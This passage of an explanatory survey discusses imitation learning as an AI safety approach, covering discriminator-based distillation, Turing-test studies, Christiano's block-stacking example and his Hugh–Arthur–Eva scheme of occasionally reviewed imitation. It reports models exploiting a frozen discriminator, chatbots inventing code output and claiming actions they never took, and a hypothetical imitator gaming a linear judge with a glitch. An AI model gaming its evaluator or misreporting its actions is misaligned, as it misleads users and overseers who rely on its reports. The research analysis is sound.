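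One objection to the equivalence is that if p_A(x) is easy to compute, developers could leave out the discriminator and simply train the imitator to give high probability to the human's actual outputs. Finn and colleagues answered that this works badly when the imitator is too small to represent everything the human does. It then spreads its probability over all the kinds of output in the data and the gaps between them, which produces nonsensical sentences or poor robot movements. An adversarially trained imitator tends to cover fewer kinds of output and avoid the gaps. This failure is better by the ratio criterion, because the human would almost never produce the outputs in the gaps.

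### Copying text with a discriminator, 2025 and 2026

According to *SODA* (2026), developers who can access a language model only through its text mostly copy it by training directly on that text. Adversarial training has recently returned as a rival method. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to train small open models to answer like OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. A second model, the discriminator, starts as a copy of the small model with an added component that outputs a score. Given both models' answers to the same prompt, it learns to score GPT-5-Chat's higher. The small model then trains by reinforcement learning with that score as its reward.

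The largest of the small models, with 14 billion parameters, had an average grade of 50.0 before training, 50.6 after training directly on the text and 52.1 after adversarial training. GPT-5-Chat got 51.7. GPT-4o graded the answers for quality. Direct training produced answers that shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's than adversarial training did, but got lower grades.

In the same work, Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator and kept training the small model against it. After about 300 steps, the model began exploiting the discriminator. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. An imitator trained this way maximizes the discriminator's score, and constant correction of that score keeps it close to its demonstrator. Using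 the criterion for safety therefore requires trusting that the discriminator will learn fast enough to correct new exploits.

Training the discriminator on only the newest version of the imitator causes the forgetting that Christiano described. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier versions. This raised average grades by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over Chi and colleagues' method, for two small models and three automated graders. In the run they examined, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. Their pool held 4,096 recent comparisons, far from a complete record of earlier imitators.

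They also proved that the best score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's probability and the imitator's, plus a constant for each prompt. Such a discriminator therefore estimates the ratio that the stronger safety bound needs. Under the older method, the discriminator picked out the answer from the demonstrator, GPT-5-Chat, 89 per cent of the time on average over the run, and the newer method's figure was slightly higher. Comparing two answers side by side is easier than judging one alone, but a total variation distance of ε still limits accuracy on pairs to 1 − (1 − ε)²/2. If the 89 per cent figure holds for prompts the discriminator has not seen, ε is at least 0.54, hundreds of times the 0.001 that was already too large. So far, these systems have become better at answering questions without becoming hard to tell from their demonstrator, which was itself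 an AI.

### Human judges

People can serve as discriminators too. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes each with undergraduates and paid online participants. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of its games when it had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet slang. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was judged human in 56 per cent. Without the persona, the rates were 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa-3.1. The rate for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was 23 per cent.

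GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's standard, but it was not indistinguishable from a human. Interrogators judged it to be the human in 73 per cent of games, so an observer who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The conversations therefore differed in some way that the interrogators noticed and misread. LLaMa-3.1's 56 per cent looks closer to guessing, but that figure is an average of 45 per cent among the undergraduates and 65 per cent among the online participants.

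Results also vary with the design of the test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, using GPT-4, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. In Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) found interrogators right in 17 of 36 final judgements, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But with only 36 games, the data are consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a true share of right answers up to 36 percentage points higher than the share of wrong ones. A sample of that size can support a claim about whether people are easily fooled, but it is far too small to establish the values of ε that would limit a rare catastrophe.

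Human interrogators are also limited discriminators in the sense defined above. They made small talk in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games. Those who said something bizarre or typed a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions were the most accurate, but few tried either. A five-minute chat does not test how a system would handle a bank account or what it would do over a month. Even if all 254 games with the persona-prompted GPT-4.5 had been harmless, its true rate of harmful conversations could have been about 1.2 per cent.

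A copycat imitates one trusted user, but GPT-4.5 was told to imitate an invented character and convince the interrogator that it was human. Jones and Bergen therefore see the test as measuring how well a model can deceive. They warn that models that deceive well could be used for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or access. Passing the test is thus better evidence of a dangerous capability than of safe behavior.

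## When the machine cannot do what the person does

The bounds on an imitator's risk are useful only if the imitator can closely match the person it copies. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano argued that most realistic systems cannot do this in any rich domain, because a machine can be superhuman in many respects and still fall short of people in others. It is then unclear what it means to copy the person.

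His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. In 95 per cent of trials, the human stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse almost exactly as the human does. Anyone who wants the blocks stacked would want the robot to work slowly. But by many natural measures of resemblance, the robot copies the human best by making the pile collapse every time.

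### Scoring the two robots

Each trial has three possible outcomes: a fast success, a slow success or a collapse. The human's probabilities for them are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. Besides the measures already defined, the comparison needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)),

which is zero when p and q are identical and infinite if p ever produces an outcome that q rules out. Its value depends on which distribution comes first.

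| Measure | Robot that always fails | Robot that always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the human in a given trial | 5% | 0% |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 97.5% | 100% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, as a share of its maximum | 85.5% | 100% |
| KL(robot ‖ human) | ln 20, about 3.0 | infinite |
| KL(human ‖ robot) | infinite | infinite |

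For the failing robot, KL(robot ‖ human) has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20. For the slow robot, that term is ln(1/0), which is infinite. KL(human ‖ robot) is infinite for both robots, because the human usually succeeds in 3 seconds and neither robot ever does. Standard training on a demonstrator's outputs minimises KL(human ‖ robot), so it gives no reason to prefer one robot to the other.

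Total variation supports Christiano's point only weakly. A robot that fails in 5 per cent of trials and stacks slowly in the rest also has a distance of 0.95, so the best judge can distinguish it from the person no more reliably than it can distinguish the robot that always fails. But the slow robot has a higher Jensen–Shannon divergence, at 95 per cent of the maximum, so training against an ideal discriminator would push it towards failing more often.

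In general, KL(robot ‖ human) is minimised when the robot's behaviour has the same distribution as the human's on those occasions when the human does something the robot can also do. If the human stacked slowly once in a million trials, the robot would stack slowly about once in 50,000 and fail the rest of the time. The ratio bound limits how much likelier any output is from the machine than from the human. A robot that always fails satisfies it with c = 20, but a robot that stacks slowly cannot satisfy it for any c, because the human never does. The ratio bound therefore rules out the useful behaviour, although it is the criterion that best protects against rare catastrophes.

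### Why the guarantee is not even wanted

Christiano withdrew the guarantee that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". He also concluded that developers should not want this guarantee, because the right behaviour in the example is one the human never shows. He saw no easy and principled way to fix this.

The same reasoning applies to dangerous work, where failure is not as harmless as a collapsed pile of blocks. Suppose pilots crash on one landing in a million, and a machine cannot land as they do but could land safely with a longer approach that no pilot uses. If crashing is the only one of the pilots' outcomes that the machine can reproduce, minimising KL(machine ‖ human) would make it crash every time, even though the pilots it imitates are careful. Developers would at least notice the crashes in a simulator, which fits Christiano's expectation that imitators fail visibly.

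In his 2016 post on reward engineering, Christiano repeated the example with a human who succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a robot whose tower always falls if it works quickly. He thought an imitator would probably work quickly and fail, since the human at least fails sometimes. Inferring the human's goal does not solve the problem either, because someone who always builds a perfect tower quickly gives no evidence about how much quality to give up for speed, or whether height matters more than stability. He considered both having the human work in a way the robot can copy and falling back on a rater's scores.

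Another possible repair is to measure how far apart two outcomes are, so that a success 7 seconds late counts as a near miss. Slow stacking then scores better than failing, provided that a collapse counts as further from success than a 7-second delay. But somebody has to decide how much worse a collapse is than a delay, and mimicry was attractive because it seemed to spare developers such judgements. There is often no obvious way to measure the distance between two written answers.

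### If the imitator is as capable as the human

The objection disappears if the robot can also stack blocks in 3 seconds, since an exact copy scores zero on every divergence in the table. The machine has to match the person on each kind of output, so general ability is not enough. Christiano later explained that he was thinking mainly of imitating a human with AI assistants, and such a team can remain more capable than the system learning to copy it.

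Later theory also distinguishes between targets that an imitator can reach and those it cannot. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the standard way of training language models, predicting each token of a text from the ones before it. If some model in the class under training matches the demonstrator exactly, the error shrinks as the data grow, however long the texts are. If none does, this guarantee fails, and the trained model's squared distance from the demonstrator can be at least proportional to ε²H, up to a ceiling, where ε² is the squared distance between the demonstrator and the best available model and H is the length of the text in tokens. A small shortfall can therefore become a large one over a long output. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no objective that adds up losses token by token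 can avoid this growth in the worst case.

Other training methods minimise the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(student ‖ teacher), where the student is the model that learns to copy. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) explain in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that this is appealing because a student of limited capacity can concentrate on the teacher's behaviours that it can represent. Their guarantees require this divergence to be finite for every candidate student. In the block example, that condition excludes every robot except the one that always fails.

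### Robots with demonstrations they cannot follow

A recent robotics experiment closely resembles Christiano's example. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated object to travel 8 metres to a goal. Ten demonstrations exceeded the object's speed limit, and ten others followed nearly the same path slowly enough for it to copy. With ordinary discriminator-based imitation, the object reached the goal in 15 per cent of trials.

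Their own method reached it in 90 per cent. It trains a second network to reconstruct the movements that the learner has made, and gives little weight to demonstrated movements that this network reconstructs badly. The range of movements treated as feasible widens as the learner gains experience. When a real four-legged robot had to walk to an object and pick it up, the success rate rose from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although each setting had only ten trials.

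This confirms that impossible demonstrations can make an imitator fail, but the remedy does not solve Christiano's case. Half of the demonstrations in the simulated task showed the slow version, but Christiano's human never stacks slowly. A method that discards whatever the robot cannot do would therefore discard the fast successes and leave only the collapses.

### Text models that fall short of their demonstrators

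A language model is never quite in the robot's position, because it can output any text and gives every token some probability. But it may lack the knowledge or reasoning to tell which text is right, and then it can copy the form of a person's answer without what made the answer correct. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes chatbots that could not run code but presented invented output, and others that claimed to have opened a link or set a reminder. Some users noticed the fabrication, but others did not comment on it, which weakens the hope that an imitator's failures will be easy to see. Imitation may not be the only cause, since developers usually train chatbots further after they have learned to predict text.

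In other studies, the gap is one of reasoning ability. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained models of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions was long and reflective, the other short. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for one family of models, with size in billions of parameters:

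| Size of the model | After copying long solutions | After copying short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The more sophisticated demonstrations helped the large models and held back the small ones. The tokens whose use changed most were largely stylistic, such as "wait" and "But", so the imitators readily picked up a strong reasoner's style. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on one long solution for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. *Beyond Templates* (2025) found that, within a single solution, small models did better as they followed more of an expert's steps, until they reached steps beyond their capacity and their success collapsed.

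A demonstrator may also know something that the imitator cannot see. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, analysed a method in which one model plays both parts, as a teacher that sees a worked solution and a student that does not. Let A be the next token, R the hidden solution and Z what the student can see. When training minimises KL(teacher ‖ student), the best possible student averages the teacher's behaviour over all the solutions that might be hidden, and the lowest loss it can reach is

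I(A; R | Z),

the amount of information that the hidden solution gives about the next token. For the fundraiser who lowers a request exactly when a donor sighs, if donors sigh half the time, a copy that reads only transcripts has a loss of ln 2 that no amount of training can remove.

Hossain and colleagues measured the gap by cutting off the student's unsuccessful attempts and having the teacher and the student each continue from the same point. At 1.7 billion parameters, the teacher reached the right answer in 77 per cent of continuations and the student in 37 per cent. At 4 billion, the figures were 67 and 50 per cent. On successful attempts, the two were nearly equal. The gap therefore shrinks as the student improves, and it matters most when the student's attempt is already going wrong.

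The harm can spread well beyond the problems used in the demonstrations. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 800 correct solutions that it had written with the answer in view. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8 to 20.2, but only to 51.0 when it was trained on 800 correct solutions it had written unaided. In a separate comparison, showing the model the full solution cut its expressions of doubt from about 180 per response to 9. Kim and colleagues concluded that the trained model had copied a confidence it had no grounds for. The solutions written with the answer in view were also about a sixth as long, so the score may have fallen partly because the model had learned to leave less room for working.

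The student's uncertainty also depends on the direction of the divergence. Minimising KL(teacher ‖ student) produces an averaged student that is at least as uncertain as the teacher typically is. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that minimising KL(student ‖ teacher) instead makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most confident choices, even though the student lacks the evidence that justified them.

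### Copying facts the imitator does not know

If a demonstrator answers questions using knowledge that a model lacks, the model might learn to guess confidently. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this. When a model was asked an unfamiliar question, its wrong answers tended to resemble the training answers to unfamiliar questions. If those training answers are changed to "I don't know", the model can learn to say that instead. A demonstrator who says "I don't know" when the model lacks the relevant knowledge is therefore easier to copy safely than one who always gives the answer.

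Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report a related finding with a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it could previously recall fell by about 15 percentage points. When they trained it only on facts it could already recall, accuracy held steady.

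Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model had picked up a habit of guessing by teaching it about invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. Both kinds were new to the model, so a habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases. With a million new facts, the model's score fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the codes. They attribute the damage mainly to new facts overwriting similar old ones. The test covers only questions the model could once answer, so it does not rule out confident guessing on questions it could never answer.

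### Text models that are too capable

Models also fail to copy people who know less than they do. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. Half of the pupils served as the comparison group and answered 69 per cent of questions correctly. Models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader, mistakes included, got 96 to 99 per cent right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the comparison group's distribution of scores was 0.006 for the other half of the pupils, 0.518 for random guessing and 0.634 to 0.773 for the models. By this measure, random guessing, which cannot do the task at all, matched the pupils better than the models did, as in the blocks example.

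Too much ability is a less basic obstacle than too little, because a strong reader can choose a wrong answer whenever it predicts that a child would. Balog and Bakken instructed their models rather than training them on the pupils' answers, so their result is little evidence about a system trained purely to predict those answers. They narrowed the gap by limiting how many statements from the text a model could retain. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on simulated learners, is more pessimistic, arguing that a model cannot truly "unknow" expert methods it has absorbed. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict text reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do.

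A model's individual mistakes can be convincing even when their overall pattern is wrong. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi, 2026), experts who did not know the source of each error found the models' errors functionally indistinguishable from students' errors. But the models differed in how well their errors matched the errors in human submissions. On the problems students struggled with most, the models' errors were more varied but less like students' errors.

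## Meeting halfway: the human works in a way the machine can copy

If a person never stacks blocks slowly, a slow robot has nothing useful to copy. Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* therefore proposed that the human look for a way of doing the task that the machine can imitate.

He was trying to combine approval-direction and imitation, which have different weaknesses. Approval-direction suits a weak system, which cannot fool its overseer, while imitation suits a powerful one, which can copy its overseer. But a system with uneven abilities might be able to manipulate a user without being able to imitate one, and then neither approach works well alone.

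### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

In Christiano's setup, Hugh is the human demonstrator, Arthur is the AI system that learns to imitate him, and Eva is a second AI system that acts as the discriminator. The task, X, might be to write an explanatory document of a certain quality. The setup requires no formal test of that quality, but Christiano assumed that Eva can learn to tell success at X from failure.

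In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva classifies their outputs as Hugh's or Arthur's. The three have different aims:

- Eva tries to classify the outputs correctly.
- Arthur tries to make Eva take its output for Hugh's. It has no other information about the task.
- Hugh must always perform the task. Within that limit, he tries to make Eva take his output for Arthur's.

Adversarial training normally treats the demonstrator's outputs as fixed data. Christiano added an aim for the demonstrator, Hugh, who tries to make his work look like Arthur's. The game continues until one of the three is stuck. Eva may be unable to tell Hugh's work from Arthur's, which means training has succeeded. Otherwise, Hugh may find no way to do the task that looks like Arthur's work, or Arthur may find no way to make his work look like Hugh's.

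Eva's verdicts therefore both train Arthur, as in any adversarial training, and show Hugh what "easy to imitate" means in practice. To learn from them, Hugh has to understand Eva's model well enough to see which behaviour would pass as Arthur's. Christiano suggested making Eva's model transparent, training Eva to explain its judgements, or giving Hugh detailed feedback so that he could learn by trial and error. He thought Hugh might also need a lot of help from AI assistants.

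### What the two can do in common

Christiano called the limit of the scheme the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. To define it, take all the successful ways of doing X. Eva's classifier partitions them into a set H, which it attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which it attributes to Arthur. The partition blocks training if both of these hold:

- Hugh cannot learn to do X in any of the ways in A.
- Arthur cannot learn to do X in any of the ways in H.

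The intersection of Hugh and Arthur can do X, relative to Eva, if Eva cannot learn a partition that blocks training. Christiano's proof shows that whenever training fails, such a partition exists:

1. Suppose play has stopped and Arthur still fails at X.
2. Hugh always succeeds at X, by the rules of the game.
3. Eva can tell success from failure, by assumption, and so can tell Arthur from Hugh.
4. Eva's classifier partitions the ways of doing X into H and A.
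5. If Arthur could find a way in H, it would use it, because that would fool Eva. If Hugh could find a way in A, he would use it for the same reason. Since play has stopped, neither can.
6. The partition therefore blocks training, and the intersection cannot do X.

So if the intersection can do X, play cannot stop while Arthur is still failing. The proof assumes that play does stop, which is a substantial assumption because adversarial training can cycle without converging.

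A single shared method is enough for success. Suppose Hugh and Arthur can both do X in some way w. Every partition puts w in either H or A. If w is in H, Arthur can use it, and if w is in A, Hugh can, so no partition blocks training. If they share no method, Eva can block training by putting everything Hugh can do in H and everything else in A, if it can learn that partition. A less discerning Eva therefore makes the intersection larger, but Eva's approval is then weaker evidence that Arthur works as Hugh does.

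The intersection can be much weaker than either party. In Christiano's example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl. Both can cross a room, but the partition into walking and crawling blocks training, so the intersection cannot move at all. The same problem can arise at any step of a longer task. Christiano thought no scheme of this kind could do better, because if the intersection cannot do a task, it seems Arthur cannot do it in a human-like way. This is a reasonable defence if human-like methods are wanted for safety. However, a hospital that only wants money for its new ward would be unable to use any method that its fundraiser could not have used.

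### The block stacker and the star

The human in *Against mimicry* usually stacks the blocks in 3 seconds and the robot needs 10, which led many measures of resemblance to favour a robot that always fails. The game can reach a better result. Hugh must always perform the task, so trials in which his pile collapses do not count as demonstrations. The rounds might go as follows:

1. Hugh stacks the blocks in 3 seconds and the untrained robot knocks them over. Eva learns that a standing pile means Hugh.
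2. The robot searches for movements that leave a standing pile and finds the 10-second method. Eva now learns that a fast success means Hugh.
3. The robot cannot go any faster. Hugh studies Eva's rule and slows down to 10 seconds.
4. Eva looks for another difference, such as a tremor in the human hand, and Hugh or the robot removes it if either can. When no difference is left, Eva can only guess.

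Hugh's demonstrations now include the slow success that was missing before. A robot that copies them exactly stacks the blocks every time. The tradeoff is 7 seconds per trial. If the task had been to stack the blocks within 5 seconds, Hugh and the robot would have shared no method, and play would have stopped at the third step.

Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which the human, Hugh, sometimes collects a star, which the machine, Arthur, cannot learn to do. Suppose that Hugh typically scores 1,000 points and that Arthur could score the same without the star.

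1. Eva learns the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human".
2. Arthur chases the star, never gets it, and finishes with 100 points. Abbeel and Ng's method can end here, with a bad player that could have been a good one.
3. Hugh inspects the rule and stops collecting stars, but still scores as many points as he can.
4. Eva trains again. Stars no longer separate the two players but points do, so Eva learns that a high score means Hugh.
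5. Arthur plays for points and reaches 1,000.

If Eva uses a linear rule, Hugh may be able to read it from the coefficients. Otherwise he can play the game and watch what makes Eva guess "human", or analyse the model with tools. Christiano expected most cases to be much harder, because a person and a machine may take different kinds of path through the game. Hugh could then steer an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", and the software would supply the machine-like movements. Or an optimization algorithm could look for a path close to Hugh's that fools Eva.

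Both Hugh and Arthur do better when Eva is wrong, so Christiano treated them as a team playing against Eva. He argued that who moves first makes no essential difference in a game between two teams. Eva can therefore choose a classifier before Hugh acts, if it is capable enough to anticipate how he will approach the task. Hugh then only has to understand one finished model, instead of everything that Eva might learn.

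### Reviewing a few decisions

Hugh cannot take part in every decision once the system is in use. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* therefore describes a version in which Arthur usually acts alone, and a review takes place only occasionally, either at random or when another AI system suspects a mistake. If Arthur answers a hospital's letters from donors, a review goes like this:

1. Arthur outputs a reply, x. The system holds it back.
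2. Hugh and Eva receive the information they need to understand the situation, but neither sees x.
3. Hugh questions Eva about how it will judge, and may consult other AI assistants.
4. Hugh writes his own reply, x′. It has to be what he would want Arthur to send, and should also look like Arthur's work.
5. Eva sees both replies and guesses which is which. A correct guess gives Eva 1 and Arthur −1, and a wrong guess gives Eva −1 and Arthur 1.

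Hiding x prevents Hugh from simply copying it, which would leave Eva guessing but teach Arthur nothing. If Eva guesses correctly with probability q, Arthur's expected payoff is

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

This payoff is −1 if Eva is always right and 0 if Eva can only guess. Arthur chooses x to maximize it as if a review were certain, so rare reviews do not weaken the incentive. But if the system reviews only one letter in 1,000 at random, a fraudulent letter has a 99.9 per cent chance of going out unreviewed, so safety depends almost entirely on what Arthur has already learned.

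### Who optimizes for consequences

Christiano claimed that, apart from Hugh's own decisions, nothing in the scheme is "explicitly or implicitly optimizing for any external consequence". This is too strong as a description of Arthur's training. Eva can tell success from failure, and in both examples it learns at some point that success is a sign that Hugh acted. Arthur then has to search for ways to succeed in order to pass as Hugh. The robot looks for any movement that leaves a standing pile, and the game player looks for ways to score points, so both are optimizing for external consequences.

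A linear rule can even reward Arthur for going beyond Hugh. If every additional point makes a player look more human, an Arthur that scores 5,000 points through a glitch looks more human than Hugh, who scores 1,000. A linear rule cannot penalize scores both below and above Hugh's. An Arthur that used the glitch in about 18 per cent of games, and scored 100 in the others, would average about 1,000 points and pass. A more flexible Eva could learn to reject the glitch, but probably only after Arthur had used it. That delay is harmless in a video game, but an Arthur with access to a hospital's bank account could do harm before Eva learned to reject what it was doing.

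The claim is more accurate about the end of training. A maximizer always prefers more money, but an Arthur that raises ten times as much as the fundraiser is recognizable as the machine. Once Eva can detect this, Arthur gains nothing by outperforming Hugh. This also depends on Arthur not trying to influence Eva's verdicts, which is a separate worry about predictors. If Hugh uses an optimization algorithm to find behaviour that fools Eva, the algorithm, not Hugh, decides part of the search, so he has to be able to check what it finds.

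Eva's verdicts offer some extra protection against catastrophes. Hugh is very unlikely to cause one, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it can treat that action as evidence that Arthur produced it. This gives Arthur an incentive to avoid catastrophes, and the system can refuse any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's. Neither safeguard works against a catastrophe that Eva fails to recognise.

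### Costs and Christiano's verdict

The most obvious drawback is the time it takes Hugh. Finding a way to do a task within a machine's abilities can be harder than doing the task, because it takes detailed knowledge of what the machine can do. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano expected that any project of this kind would have to collect its own data. He would not have been surprised if this meant paying thousands of dollars or having researchers or volunteers spend hundreds of hours. He also advised against starting with real-time tasks, which give the human little opportunity to use AI help, and suggested board games, turn-based video games and simple pixel art.

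Eva has to be transparent enough for Hugh to know which kinds of behaviour would look like an AI's. Christiano considered this a new sense of transparency, and thought the difficulty of achieving it would be hard to judge without trying. Eva and Arthur also have to be roughly equal in ability. Otherwise Eva either gives Arthur little guidance or accepts outputs that differ from Hugh's in important ways. Christiano took this condition from experiments with generative adversarial networks.

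The machine can do some tasks only by techniques that no human can reproduce, so the two have no method in common. For these tasks, Christiano proposed having AI assistants help Hugh. He also hoped that such help would let imitators exceed human ability. He was less sure that it would work for imitation than for approval-direction.

When Christiano published the scheme in 2015, he thought it should make people more optimistic about combining flexibility with safety. By May 2016 he was more guarded, writing that the proposal faced many challenges and that it was not at all clear whether it could work. He still listed experiments with it, or with other ways of producing demonstrations a machine can imitate, as one of three research directions he found especially promising. He also suspected that developers were already meeting their systems halfway, without calling it that, by choosing tasks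 and methods the systems could copy.

### People who adapt to a robot

The experiment closest to the block stacker came ten years later. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, asked 15 people to demonstrate two tasks with a hand-held gripper, moving a peg from one vial to another around an obstacle and tracing a circle on a table five times. Without guidance, they often moved outside the robot's workspace or faster than its speed limit.

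The system first used the robot's movements to learn how the robot responds to commands. For each demonstrated movement, one model estimated the command that would produce it, and a second predicted where that command would take the robot. The larger the gap between the prediction and the demonstration, the less feasible the movement. The gripper's handle vibrated during infeasible movements, and a screen showed afterwards which parts of the path had been infeasible. People adapted by staying inside the workspace and slowing down.

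In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) gave people a different kind of feedback. Their robots had already learned from one skilled operator, and new demonstrators often disrupted that learning by doing the task another way. An indicator turned red when a person's action differed from what the robot would have done in a familiar situation, and stayed green otherwise. If more than 5 per cent of a demonstration was incompatible, the system rejected it and showed the person the three worst stretches beside similar moments from the original operator's demonstrations.

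The table gives the success rates of the trained robots. The figures for Takahashi and colleagues are for people who had both the vibration and the screen.

| Study | Task | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi and colleagues | Moving the peg | 0% | 90% |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Tracing the circle | 26.7% | 88% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Sliding a fried egg from a pan onto a plate | 30% | 85% |
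| Gandhi and colleagues | Putting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Putting a hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 20.8% | 31.8% |

Before the new demonstrations, the egg-plating robot succeeded 60 per cent of the time, so demonstrations without feedback made it worse. Both studies used small groups. In every task except the nut task, everyone gave demonstrations without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

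Takahashi and colleagues also set their learning algorithm to ignore infeasible movements. With all the demonstrations available, this made almost no difference (90 per cent against 88 for the peg, and 88 per cent either way for the circle). Changing what people did therefore seems to have mattered more than the filtering, which supports the central idea of meeting halfway.

The feedback had drawbacks of the kind Christiano predicted. Vibration alone made circle tracing significantly more effortful and frustrating. The system also showed people which parts of a movement were infeasible but not how to correct them, so anyone without specialist knowledge might need a lot of trial and error. Gandhi and colleagues also warn that their method treats the first operator's preferences as correct, so if that operator pours the cereal before the milk, the system will steer everyone else towards doing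 the same. Christiano's Hugh has some protection against this, because he adapts only in ways that still achieve what he wants.

Both systems filled Eva's second role, showing people what the machine could copy. Takahashi and colleagues' signal came from a model of the robot's limits, and Gandhi and colleagues' came from the robot's existing policy. Neither system had an Eva in the full sense, because neither had a discriminator that learned to tell the human from the machine.

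### Machine teachers that adapt to their students

In most later work on adapting demonstrations, the teacher is a program, often one with information the student lacks. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable" when the student can learn only the average of its actions.

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, trained the teacher to avoid this. The teacher maximizes its reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with the student:

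E[r(s, a) − KL(π_T ‖ π_S)],

where r is the reward for action a in state s, and π_T and π_S are the policies of the teacher and the student. In one test, the direct route to a goal ran through a maze where the teacher could tell safe squares from lava but the student could not. An ordinary teacher took the direct route and its students failed. The penalized teacher went the long way round, and its students reached the goal every time. In a harder test, a simulated drone had to avoid obstacles using a camera, and the student's success rate rose from 38 to 46 per cent. For a robot arm opening a drawer it rose from 61 to 88 per cent, partly because the teacher had learned not to block the camera's view of the handle.

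Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, restrict the teacher instead of penalizing it. Their system learns a representation of the situation that contains only what both teacher and student can observe, and the teacher must act on that alone. This is close to a literal intersection, but of information rather than abilities. They object that a penalty changes the original task and needs careful tuning. In Messikommer and colleagues' drawer test, success rates ranged from 77 to 95 per cent across four settings of the penalty.

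Pressure to perform can undo the restriction. Mammadov and colleagues had to stop the reward from influencing the shared representation, because otherwise the teacher's private information leaked back into it. A similar problem could arise with Hugh if his employer pays him by results, since he would then have a reason to use methods Arthur cannot copy.

A good teacher may also be hard to imitate for unexpected reasons. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scripted teacher that almost always succeeded at its tasks but often taught badly. The hardest task was to fit letter-shaped pegs into slots with a clearance of about 4 millimetres. The teacher paused before some movements, so its demonstrations labelled those scenes "hold". A student with no memory could then hold for ever, because the scene stayed the same while it held. One student failed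 all 240 of its trials, usually with the peg already in place. The teacher also gripped each peg exactly where it planned to, so students never saw how to recover from a slightly misplaced grip.

Zhang and colleagues shortened the pauses, varied the grip and added corrections of the students' own mistakes. The official score on this task rose from 0.44 to 0.82 with 32 per cent more demonstrations and the same network, and later to 0.88. Because they made several changes together, it is uncertain how much each contributed. They found every problem by hand and said the missing step was automatic detection, which Christiano wanted Eva to do.

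### Fitting a teacher's text to its student

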